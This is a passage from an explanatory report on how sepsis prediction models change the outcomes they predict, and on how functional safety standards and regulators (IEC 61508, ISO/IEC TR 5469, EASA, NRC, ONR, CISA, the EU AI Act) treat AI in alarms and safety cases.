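Whether retraining causes oscillation depends on how strongly the resulting risk responds to the score. Let $h(\rho)$ be the risk that results when the hospital uses a score of $\rho$. A higher score leads to more treatment, so $h$ slopes downwards. Liley and colleagues consider the point where the score equals the resulting risk. They prove that if a small rise in the score at that point lowers the risk by at least as much, the scores from successive versions will almost always end up alternating between two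 values. If the response is weak enough, the scores settle on a single value.

Suppose the hospital has no threshold and gives more treatment the higher the score, so that

$$h(\rho)=0.4-0.5\rho$$

A score of 40% still halves the risk to 20%. Successive retrained versions give scores of 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and eventually settle at 26.7%. The final model is stable and perfectly calibrated, but 26.7% of these patients develop sepsis. Only 20% did under the original score, even though that score looked twice as high as it should have been. Retraining for accuracy has therefore increased cases by a third. The original score would be a bad choice only if the drawbacks of the extra treatment outweighed its benefits, and accuracy does not measure that balance.

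As *Performative Prediction* recounts, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast changes economic activity and so invalidates itself. Three other scholars replied that a forecast can in principle equal the outcome it causes, as long as the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. The 30% threshold makes the response discontinuous. Any score below 30% leads to a risk of 40%, and any higher score leads to a risk of 20%, so no score can match the risk that results when the hospital acts on it.

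Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is possible however predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. In the example, the hospital could give half the patients a score of 29.9% and the other half 30%. About 30% of all the patients would develop sepsis, so the scores would be right on average, but only because half the patients went without treatment.

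A better fitting method does not remove the problem. Liley and colleagues show that observed performance can get worse even as the fitting method improves, which might lead a hospital to reject a better model. The first step towards a remedy is to specify which risk the model should predict. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* describes models for intensive care as predicting the risk that patients would face without the system, which is 40% throughout in the example. But once every high-risk patient triggers an alert, nobody can observe that risk directly.

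### Sepsis models and the doctors they learn from

Epic, whose record system many US hospitals use, released a sepsis model in 2018. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model's developers dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Its score could therefore rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis.

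A University of Michigan team tested the model in 2021 on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, excluding scores that came after a clinician had acted. Its AUROC, the chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without, was 0.63, compared with the company's figures of 0.76 to 0.83. When a 2024 Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues used only predictions made before treatment began, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. A review of studies up to August 2025, reported by TechTarget, puts the model's average at 0.65.

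Those results concern the original version, which more than 100 healthcare organisations still used in August 2025. By then, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had moved to the second version, whose better live results at four health systems appeared earlier. Wong and colleagues also measured the second version's performance before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, and found an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90, slightly below the overall range of 0.82 to 0.92. The second version seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the first.

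Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided any influence from the model's own alerts by running the second version silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. They scored 198,494 visits against three definitions of sepsis, using for each a threshold that balanced misses against false alarms:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Flagged visits with sepsis | Median lead time |
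|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

When the model ran silently, it scored 0.89 under Sepsis-3, within the range that Wong and colleagues found with live alerts under the same definition. This gives no sign that live alerts greatly inflated the model's accuracy, though the hospitals were different. Even when alerts are silent, the recorded outcome still depends on doctors. Two of the three definitions partly use orders for cultures or antibiotics to date sepsis, and a patient whose infection nobody noticed might never count as a case.

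Dutta and colleagues also tested the model without predictions made after doctors had ordered cultures or antibiotics, and its performance barely changed. But when they used only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They nevertheless conclude that performance before clinical recognition did not fall significantly. This conclusion gives the drop too little weight, although a measure that depends on how common sepsis is rose at the same time, so the restriction had probably also changed the mix of patients.

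The second version of Epic's model may also have been fitted to records of patients whom the first one affected. At the four health systems in Wong's study, the first version was sending live alerts before the switch. The second was then adjusted to each site's past records, some of which probably date from the time of those alerts. The first version was so inaccurate that it may have changed few outcomes, but a third version will be fitted to records of patients treated while the better second version was in use.

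Rival systems have similar gaps in their evidence. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Duke Health's Sepsis Watch in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. Wong and colleagues say that reported accuracy has generally been better for Sepsis Watch and two other systems, COMPOSER and TREWS, than for Epic's second version, but those figures come from different patients. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined a children's model whose alerts interrupted nurses and led clinicians to meet about the patient. Those meetings could have changed the outcomes the researchers used to score the model.

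### Do the alerts help patients?

A model can predict sepsis accurately without preventing any. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models*, explain what a historical test can show about benefit. If nobody acted on alerts in the historical data, the number of true positives is the most events that the alerts could have prevented. Let *TP* be that number and *r* the share of the original risk that remains after treatment. If *r* is the same for every patient, then

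$$\text{events prevented}=(1-r)\,TP$$

With *r* at 50%, a model with 100 true positives prevents 50 events and one with 80 prevents 40. But treatment rarely helps everyone equally. Two models could have identical hit rates, but if one mostly identifies patients who are already too ill to save and the other identifies patients who would respond to treatment, only the second would save many lives.

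Repeated predictions make historical tests even less informative. A model may score a patient every 15 minutes, and once staff respond to an alert, all the patient's later measurements reflect that response. Schuler and colleagues find that counting every time point separately, as many evaluators do, gives no meaningful estimate without very strong assumptions. Counting only each patient's first alert at least gives an upper limit on preventable events.

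Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces alerts can also mislead. Dutta and colleagues describe a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after alerts based on Epic's model began. They warn that the drop may have occurred because staff recognised more mild cases. Suppose a hospital has 100 recorded cases and 20 deaths. If greater awareness adds 50 mild cases and one of those patients dies, recorded mortality falls from 20% to 14% although the alerts have saved nobody. Evaluators can avoid this by counting deaths among all patients, whether or not anyone diagnosed sepsis.

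Randomised trials deal with most of these problems because chance decides who gets the alerts. The best evidence on sepsis alerts comes from a trial of a simple rule, not machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024) reports a trial of about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The software sent an alert if a patient had at least two of three danger signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and reduced alertness. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all wards eventually received the alerts, in random order.

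After adjustment, patients on wards with alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). In a stepped-wedge trial, more patients have alerts later on, so anything else that changes over time can distort the result. This trial ran partly during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment. The trial is still good evidence that alerting staff can save lives. Machine-learned alerts should have to do better than three danger signs to justify their cost.

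*Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration* (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller trial of a model fitted to data. The trial randomised 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to usual care, with or without a sepsis warning shown to doctors and pharmacists, apparently from the first version of Epic's model. With the warning, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial was too small to show whether the alerts prevented deaths, but it suggests that a poor predictor can be useful if its alerts reach someone who acts on them quickly, which accuracy figures could not have revealed.

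### Has the model drifted, or have its alerts worked?

Suppose a hospital finds that only 20% of patients given a 40% risk of sepsis now develop it. The model may have become less accurate because the patients or data changed, which is called drift, or the alerts may be preventing half the cases. Poursoltan and colleagues add that staff may have changed how they work, or that the hospital may be seeing different kinds of patients. The hospital risks the oscillation described above if it retrains a model that was working, but if it mistakes drift for success, it keeps using an inaccurate model.

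Some comparisons can help to tell them apart:

| What to examine | If the alerts are preventing events | If the model has drifted |
|---|---|---|
| When the observed risk fell | Soon after the alerts went live | Often after some other change, such as new laboratory equipment |
| Patients just below the alert threshold | Risk is about the same as before | Risk has often changed too |
| High-scoring patients whom nobody treated | Risk is about the same as before | Risk has changed |
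| Wards where the alerts are off | Risk at each score is about the same as before | Risk has often changed too |

No single comparison is decisive. For example, drift may affect only the sickest patients, and nurses who have learned from the alerts may become more watchful on wards without alerts.

Staff can also change how they respond to alerts while the model stays the same. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, mention that clinicians' willingness to use TREWS depended on their earlier experience with it. If staff in the example started ignoring alerts, sepsis among high-scoring patients would rise from 20% back towards 40%, and the model would appear more accurate even though it no longer helped patients.

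Feng and colleagues examine whether a hospital can monitor a model using only patients who did not get extra treatment. An overall AUROC for these patients does not work well because most of them had low scores. It is better to compare patients with the same score over time, for instance by checking whether about 40% of untreated patients with a score of 40% still develop sepsis. This works if either of two conditions holds.

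One assumption is that, among patients with the same score and other recorded features, the decision to treat is unrelated to who would have become ill without treatment. This often fails because a doctor may treat a patient who looks grey and confused, even if nobody has recorded those signs.

The other condition allows for such unrecorded judgement but requires its effect to stay constant. Suppose doctors pick out the sickest patients for treatment, so that only 30% of untreated patients with a score of 40% develop sepsis. If the figure is still 30% a year later, there is no sign of drift. If it has fallen to 20%, the model may have drifted, or the doctors may have become better at choosing whom to treat. The hospital would need other evidence to tell whether their decisions had changed.

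Feng and colleagues use a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small differences between expected and observed outcomes and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. They tested it on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. When they left the model unchanged, the chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. When they kept retraining the model, it adapted and stayed calibrated, so retraining can be the right response to real drift. Feng and colleagues warn against using the same patients' outcomes for both retraining and monitoring, because this can bias the check.

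The method becomes slower as staff trust the model more. To distinguish a true risk of 30% from a predicted risk of 40%, a hospital needs roughly 100 untreated patients with that prediction. That means about 200 patients in total if doctors treat half of them, and about 2,000 if they treat 95%. A hospital where everyone follows the alerts might not notice for years that they have become inaccurate.

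### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to record what people did. For every alert, the hospital should log the score, when someone saw it, what they ordered and when the treatment began. It should also log whether a doctor had already planned the treatment, because otherwise evaluators will credit the alert for it. Much of this is already in the record system. Recording the rest takes staff time, and busy nurses may click the first option on a form to close it. Even with a complete log, the hospital cannot know what would have happened without the alert.

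Causal estimates are meant to fill that gap without an experiment. A simple comparison of treated with untreated patients would be misleading, because doctors treat the sickest. Regression discontinuity, one method that Poursoltan and colleagues list, instead compares patients just below and just above the alert threshold. Patients with scores of 29% and 31% are nearly alike, but only the second group triggers alerts. If 29% of the first group and 16% of the second develop sepsis, the alerts are probably responsible for most of the difference. However, the result applies only near the threshold and provides little information about patients with a score of 80%.

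A hospital that introduces alerts one ward at a time can compare wards that have them with wards that don't have them yet. *AI as an intervention* also recommends using past data to simulate how a model would have changed outcomes. All these estimates rely on assumptions that the data cannot fully confirm, so analysts should report how large an unmeasured difference between patients would overturn the result.

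Randomised trials need fewer assumptions but many more patients. If 10% of alerted patients would otherwise die and the alerts reduce this to 9%, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Schuler and colleagues point out that alerts are easy to randomise, because the software can simply suppress them in the control group. But a nurse who receives alerts about some patients may watch the others differently, which would make the alerts look less effective. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem but requires an even larger trial.

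Drift and retraining continue after a trial ends, so Liley and colleagues suggest keeping a permanent hold-out set of patients, preferably chosen at random, for whom the score never guides treatment. Their outcomes show the risk without alerts, so developers can use those outcomes to train the next version. The hold-out set also shows whether the alerts still help.

In the retraining example, the hospital could withhold alerts from 100 out of 1,000 patients. About 40 of the 100 would develop sepsis, instead of 20 if they had received alerts. In a group that size, the measured risk would usually be between 30% and 50%, high enough to show that the alerts should continue. With only 50 patients, it could easily come out at 26%, and the next version might wrongly stop the alerts. Withholding alerts from 100 patients would cause about 20 extra cases of sepsis, while the retraining error it prevents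 would cause 200.

Liley and colleagues also describe a way to update a model without withholding anything. The hospital keeps the old model and adds the new one as a second stage, which estimates the risk that remains after staff have acted on the first score. The new model then works in the setting where it was trained. But staff have to respond to one score after another, and in some of their simulations the scores became chaotic. This part of their work did not go through peer review.

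### Is it wrong to withhold an alert?

The ethical objection rests mainly on the 20 extra cases. A hospital that believes its alerts work would be leaving some patients at greater risk to collect data, often without asking them. A silent trial before adoption is easier to defend because nobody relies on the system yet, whereas staff who have adopted an alert have presumably concluded that patients are better off with it. Doctors owe their care to the patient in front of them, and that patient doesn't benefit from improvements to the next version of the model.

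Supporters of a withheld group can reply that a hospital may adopt an alert without knowing that it helps. The example assumes that treatment halves the risk, but a real hospital often has only accuracy figures, which set an upper limit on the benefit. Alerts can also do harm. In Dutta's study, nearly nine in ten flagged visits did not involve sepsis, and acting on such alerts would give some people unnecessary antibiotics and take staff away from other patients. People in the withheld group still get usual care, and their doctors can still treat them. Without a comparison group, a hospital may keep a harmful alert or retrain a useful one until it fails, and the patients this harms have not consented either.

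This reply is convincing when the benefit is unproven, but much weaker once a good trial has shown that the same alert saves lives among similar patients. The hospital should then look for designs that leave nobody without a warning. It could randomise patients between two models, as Schuler and colleagues suggest, or between two alert thresholds. These comparisons show which version is better but not what the risk would be with no alert, so they cannot fully replace the withheld group as a source of training data. The hospital could also withhold alerts only from patients just above the threshold, who would probably be harmed least by going without, and only while collecting data for a new version.

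Alerts are easiest to withhold before people depend on them. Wong and colleagues say that the ideal test would have run both versions of Epic's model silently, but that this was not feasible because the hospitals already relied on the alerts for care. A hospital introducing a new alert usually cannot train all its staff at once, so some wards have to wait anyway. Drawing lots to decide which wards go first gives the hospital a randomised comparison without making any ward wait longer than it otherwise would.

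## What do safety standards and regulators require?

A hospital treats enough patients with sepsis to test its sepsis alerts in a randomised trial. The owner of a hydrogen fuelling station cannot test leak alarms this way, because serious leaks are rare and a single one could kill everyone nearby. Industries with such hazards have spent decades agreeing how much protection each hazard needs and what evidence of that protection an owner must have. Most of their standards predate modern machine learning, and regulators are still working out how AI fits into them.

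### From a hazard to an integrity level

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. Its main international standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and several industries have their own versions.

The work starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers and operators go through a plant one part at a time and ask what would happen if the flow were too high, too low, absent, or reversed. They estimate how often each hazard would arise and how much harm it would do. Good practice under IEC 61508 is to design the hazard out if possible, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users.

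Suppose a station pumps hydrogen to a ship through pipes in a closed room. Hydrogen can burn when it makes up between 4% and 75% of the air. The station has several layers of protection. Strong pipes make leaks rare, an alarm prompts an operator to stop the pump, and an automatic shutdown device, called a trip, closes the valves when hydrogen reaches 4%.

Let *d* be the number of serious leaks per year and let each *P* be the probability that one layer fails when a leak occurs. If the layers fail independently, and every leak that gets past them all causes an explosion, then

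$$\text{explosions per year}=d\times P_1\times P_2\times\dots$$

Suppose serious leaks occur once in five years, so *d* is 0.2 per year, and the owner will tolerate no more than one explosion in 10,000 years. If the trip is the only layer counted, it may fail in at most 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of leaks, or one in 2,000.

IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Failures allowed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures allowed per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
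|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The station's trip therefore has to meet level 3, and this applies to the whole chain from the gas sensor to the valve.

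Engineers can calculate part of this figure from how equipment wears out. If a valve sticks on average once in 100 years and the owner tests it every year, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for about six months. The probability that it is stuck when a leak occurs is about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If the owner tests it only every ten years, the probability is about 0.05.

Design mistakes do not follow this pattern, so IEC 61508 requires more rigorous methods of specifying, building and testing software at higher safety integrity levels. A learned model's errors are closer to design mistakes than to wear. If the model misreads a pattern of sensor readings, it may do so every time, and an annual test that uses a different pattern will not reveal the problem.

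*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) explains that the highest safety level is D for cars but A for aircraft, so levels from different industries are easy to confuse. When assigning a level, carmakers also consider whether the driver could control the situation, so an airbag that inflates for no reason belongs in level D.

### How much credit can an alarm earn?

Risk-reduction credit is the share of a hazard's risk that a safety analysis assumes an alarm or device removes. Any credit for the station's alarm makes the trip's target easier to meet:

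| Assumed failures of the alarm and the operator's response | Failures allowed for the trip | Level needed |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 1 in 2,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 |

A level 1 trip is much cheaper than a level 3 trip, so an owner has a financial reason to believe a vendor who says that an AI leak alarm is 99% reliable. If the owner gives the alarm this much credit and buys the level 1 trip, but operators stop only half of the leaks, the station can expect an explosion about once in 200 years instead of once in 10,000. If the owner had given the alarm no credit and bought the level 3 trip, the same response would have halved the risk, to one explosion in 20,000 years.

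Analysts seldom assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by more than a factor of ten. They usually allow this much only if the alarm is clear, the operator has a written and practised response, and there is enough time to carry it out. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, sets the same limit for protection that depends on an ordinary control system. EEMUA 191, the British alarm guide, advises against claiming a factor of more than 100 for any operator action, however simple.

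The detector's accuracy has little effect on the credit. Suppose an AI model detects 95% of leaks, operators respond correctly and in time to 90% of its alerts, and the valve they close works 99% of the time. The whole chain works for 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 85%, of leaks. It fails about 15% of the time, which is too often to justify credit for a tenfold risk reduction. Even with a perfect detector, it would fail about 11% of the time, which is still too often. To earn more credit, the owner would have to give operators more time or a simpler task.

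Like any second channel, the alarm must also be independent of the trip to be credited, so the two should not share a gas sensor.

### How the standards classify AI

Mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it, according to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024). India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, describes the same gap. Developers build AI using methods very different from those that safety standards recommend, so they need other arguments to show that it is safe.

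TR 5469 first classifies AI by how people use it:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety system and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside a safety system but cannot make its decisions, for example because it only diagnoses faults |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop a safety function that can make automatic decisions |
| B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety function that cannot make automatic decisions |
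| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it |

It then classifies the technology by how far known methods can assure it. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. One product can contain more than one class. For example, a trained neural network in Class II or III may run on ordinary software libraries in Class I.

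At usage level D, developers can apply the existing approach to risk reduction to any class of technology, and the model may keep learning while in use. At every other level, the report identifies no adequate way to assure Class III technology, and models may learn only during development. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to put a product in level D.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, October 2026) shows how difficult this choice can be. It describes an AI system designed to help operators during ship fuelling by estimating the size of a leak from early sensor readings, then forecasting how the gas will spread. A separate conventional system shuts everything down if the gas reaches the flammable limit. Because the AI cannot stop that system from working, the paper classifies the AI as level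 D.

Level C seems more accurate. The forecast is meant to let operators act before a shutdown becomes necessary, which changes how often the shutdown system has to work. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes this "demand rate". The forecast could also raise the rate. If operators kept fuelling through small leaks because the forecast looked reassuring, serious leaks might increase from one in five years to one a year. Explosions would then be five times as likely, even though the shutdown system was as reliable as before.

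TR 5469 provides information and examples but does not set requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements but is used while a subject is still developing. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect systems containing AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. The comment period on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development. A developer putting a learned model in a general industrial safety function therefore still has to negotiate much of the evidence with an assessor.

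### How much authority does the machine have?

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power also classify AI by its authority over decisions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have each published a set of levels. The consultancy Adelard proposed another for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). They correspond roughly as follows:

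| What the AI does | EASA | NRC | Adelard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provides information | Level 0 or 1 | Level 1, insight | Information |
| Recommends an action | Level 1, assistance | Level 2, collaboration | Advice |
| Acts under human supervision | Level 2, cooperation or collaboration | Level 3, operation | Limited control |
| Acts with little or no supervision | Level 3, advanced automation | Level 4, full autonomy | Full autonomy |

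Most warning systems inform or advise, so they rank low on all three scales, but they may still be hard to assure. Adelard points out that operators may not easily notice when an AI system has left out important information. Operators can often check information against another source, but checking the reasons behind a recommendation is much harder. An AI system that controls a single valve has more authority, yet its possible failures may be easier to list, because the valve can only open or close at the wrong time or by the wrong amount.

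In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough; the person also needs a workable role, with training, suitable alerts, and a way to override the system and recover from its errors. EASA also proposes that an organisation's AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should meet requirements proportionate to the risk. An operator who glances at an alert and agrees with it has not fully and independently verified it.

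EASA is still developing its rules. On 10 November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the high-risk requirements of the EU AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA's September paper lists the first proposal, but not the second, among its recent work. EASA (2026) also released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper on AI in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft covers level 3 for the first time, including operations in which the human is remote or absent.

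The NRC's strategic plan for 2023–2027 describes its levels as notional, so they are a way to discuss AI rather than rules for approving it. In September 2024, the NRC published joint principles with ONR and the Canadian nuclear regulator that cover an application's safety significance as well as its autonomy. Both matter for warnings. For example, a system that recommends when to evacuate a reactor building has little authority but high safety significance.

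British nuclear law sets goals and leaves the choice of technology to the site operator. The operator must reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), found that the regulator's safety principles were strong but that the guidance on applying them needed interpretation for AI. ONR (2024) later published a policy paper on how its approach fits the government's five principles for AI, which include safety and accountability.

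ONR then worked with companies and other regulators to test its approach on two proposed uses of AI: reading X-ray images of welds and sorting nuclear waste. The work ran between September 2025 and March 2026. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports no fundamental reason these uses would be incompatible with existing regulation, but says this is not a formal regulatory position. Neither use involves a live alarm. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an international body, ran a similar exercise on AI that monitors nuclear power plants in real time, and Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reported the results in April.

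Adelard is less optimistic about the AI itself. It thinks anyone is very unlikely to gain enough confidence in an AI component's behaviour, so it would base the safety argument on the wider system. It also recommends developing and testing assurance methods on AI with no more than limited control before attempting full autonomy. ONR's finding is compatible with this, because a regulator can accept a plant with a poorly understood component if other equipment limits the harm that component can do.

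### What the cyber agencies recommend

On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, with CISA as the lead US agency, published voluntary advice for the owners of power grids, waterworks and other infrastructure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) covers AI connected to equipment that controls physical processes. It is more practical than most of the standards.

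The agencies recommend testing AI first on dedicated test equipment, where simple simulations let engineers make changes quickly. Owners should then use more realistic test systems that include real controllers and other hardware. They should try the AI on the live system only after enough of this testing.

Once the AI is in use, owners should keep a list of every AI component and everything that depends on it. They should also log the AI's inputs and outputs, and the log should identify the AI separately from human users and other machines so that investigators can tell who or what made a decision. Owners should know the conditions in which the AI becomes unreliable, what false alarms and misses to expect, and how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real events. The agencies advise particular caution if AI directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before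 operators notice it.

They also advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI. Adding AI inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail, so owners should include these in their existing safety and emergency procedures. The agencies don't say what the thresholds should be, which is reasonable for advice that covers both dams and traffic lights. But an owner could technically follow the advice by setting a threshold so lax that the AI would never cross it.

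For security, the agencies recommend designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent connection back into it. This makes it harder for an attacker who takes over the AI to reach the controls. It also improves safety because it helps prevent an ordinary software fault in the AI from interfering with a trip.

### When does the EU AI Act cover a warning system?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes legal duties on AI intended for certain high-risk uses. One such use is as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

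The Act as adopted defines a safety component as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property. According to an explanatory passage, safety components of critical infrastructure directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Components used only for cybersecurity do not count.

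A system can therefore be high-risk even if it only monitors or warns. An AI leak alarm on a city's gas network would probably qualify, while a model that forecasts electricity demand to help a utility buy power more cheaply probably would not. A forecast of how much charge the grid's batteries will hold is harder to classify, because operators might use it both to run the market and to prevent blackouts.

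An exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. It would be hard to apply to an alarm meant to make people act in an emergency. An owner who claimed risk-reduction credit for an AI alarm would also struggle to argue that it was not a safety component, because the credit means the plant's safety depends on the alarm.

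The infrastructure entry does not list weather forecasting, earthquake warning or river flood warning, so many public warning systems seem to fall outside it. AI in medical devices comes under the Act by another route, and aviation has its own route through EASA.

The European Commission was supposed to issue guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. It published a draft on 19 May and invited comments until 23 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Such guidelines help companies with borderline cases, but only the courts can settle what the Act means.

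The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its training data, and document how it works. The system must record events automatically and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also allow effective human oversight, and its overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must reduce the risk of feedback loops. For critical infrastructure, the provider can assess its own compliance without an outside body.

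The organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained people with authority to act, monitor the system, and normally keep its logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't set a maximum failure rate or require a safety case, so a company could comply with every duty and still not know whether it can credit its alarm with a tenfold reduction in risk.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. A later EU law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). In general, systems already in use by then come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. If developers retrain such a warning system every few months, whether the duties apply may depend on whether retraining counts as a significant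 design change.

### A short safety case for a leak forecaster

As an example of a complete argument, suppose the hydrogen station's owner wants to add a forecaster like the one Flehmig and colleagues designed. The safety case covers one room, one set of sensors and one frozen version of the model. Its top claim is that, with the forecaster in use, explosions will occur no more than once in 10,000 years.

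ONR's project used a mock assurance case with three main claims: people have defined the requirements well enough, the system meets them at first, and it will continue to meet them. The station's case applies the same idea to the trip and the operators as well as the AI:

| Claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The trip is reliable enough without the AI | A level 3 assessment from sensor to valve, and regular tests | The trip fails tests more often than the assessment assumed |
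| 2. The AI cannot interfere with the trip | A one-way data link, and tests in which engineers crash or overload the AI during a simulated leak | Any test in which the trip is late or does not work |
| 3. The AI does not make serious leaks more common | A rule that operators stop fuelling at any confirmed leak, and simulator trials with and without the forecast | Operators with the forecast keep fuelling for longer |
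| 4. The forecasts are accurate enough to show to operators | Controlled gas releases in the actual room, with results for misses and calibration | Gas levels often exceed the forecast's stated upper limit |
| 5. The first four claims will remain true | Logs, repeated tests after every change, and a named person who can switch the forecast off | Someone changes the sensors, room or model without new tests |

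The AI receives no risk-reduction credit, so the first claim doesn't depend on its accuracy. The third claim needs a safety margin. If the trip fails once in 5,000 leaks, serious leaks could increase from one in five years to one in two years before the risk exceeded the target. If the trip only just met its requirement of one failure in 2,000, any increase in serious leaks would put the risk above the target.

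The published design would not yet satisfy this case. Flehmig and colleagues use the same sensor inputs for the AI and the shutdown system. This is acceptable if the shutdown system is credited with all of the risk reduction and the data link cannot disturb it, but the AI's forecast would give no independent warning of a broken sensor. If the sensor read zero during a leak, the screen would look reassuring and the shutdown system would not activate.

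The evidence for the fourth claim is also incomplete. The researchers tested the model on hydrogen releases in an open-ended rectangular channel because they knew of no open data from a ship's tank room. Its average error in hydrogen concentration was about 0.018. This is probably a fraction of the air's volume, in which case the error is 1.8 percentage points, nearly half of the 4% flammable limit. When the model forecasts 3%, the true concentration could therefore be above the limit. The model's confidence bounds were well calibrated on the test data, so the station should show operators the upper bound instead of the central estimate.

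Even if the forecaster receives no credit, it could prevent costly shutdowns and let operators act earlier. After some years of drills and real leaks, the owner might have enough evidence to ask for a modest credit, but only with separate sensors.

### Can a safety case be trusted?

In 2006, leaking fuel caught fire aboard a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case left more than 40% of the hazards open, and that people had treated it as paperwork for an aircraft they already assumed to be safe.

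In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. A neat argument can then increase confidence in the system without making it safer. This is a serious danger for AI because a developer can always produce more test results, and a long table of good results can distract readers from a situation that nobody tested.

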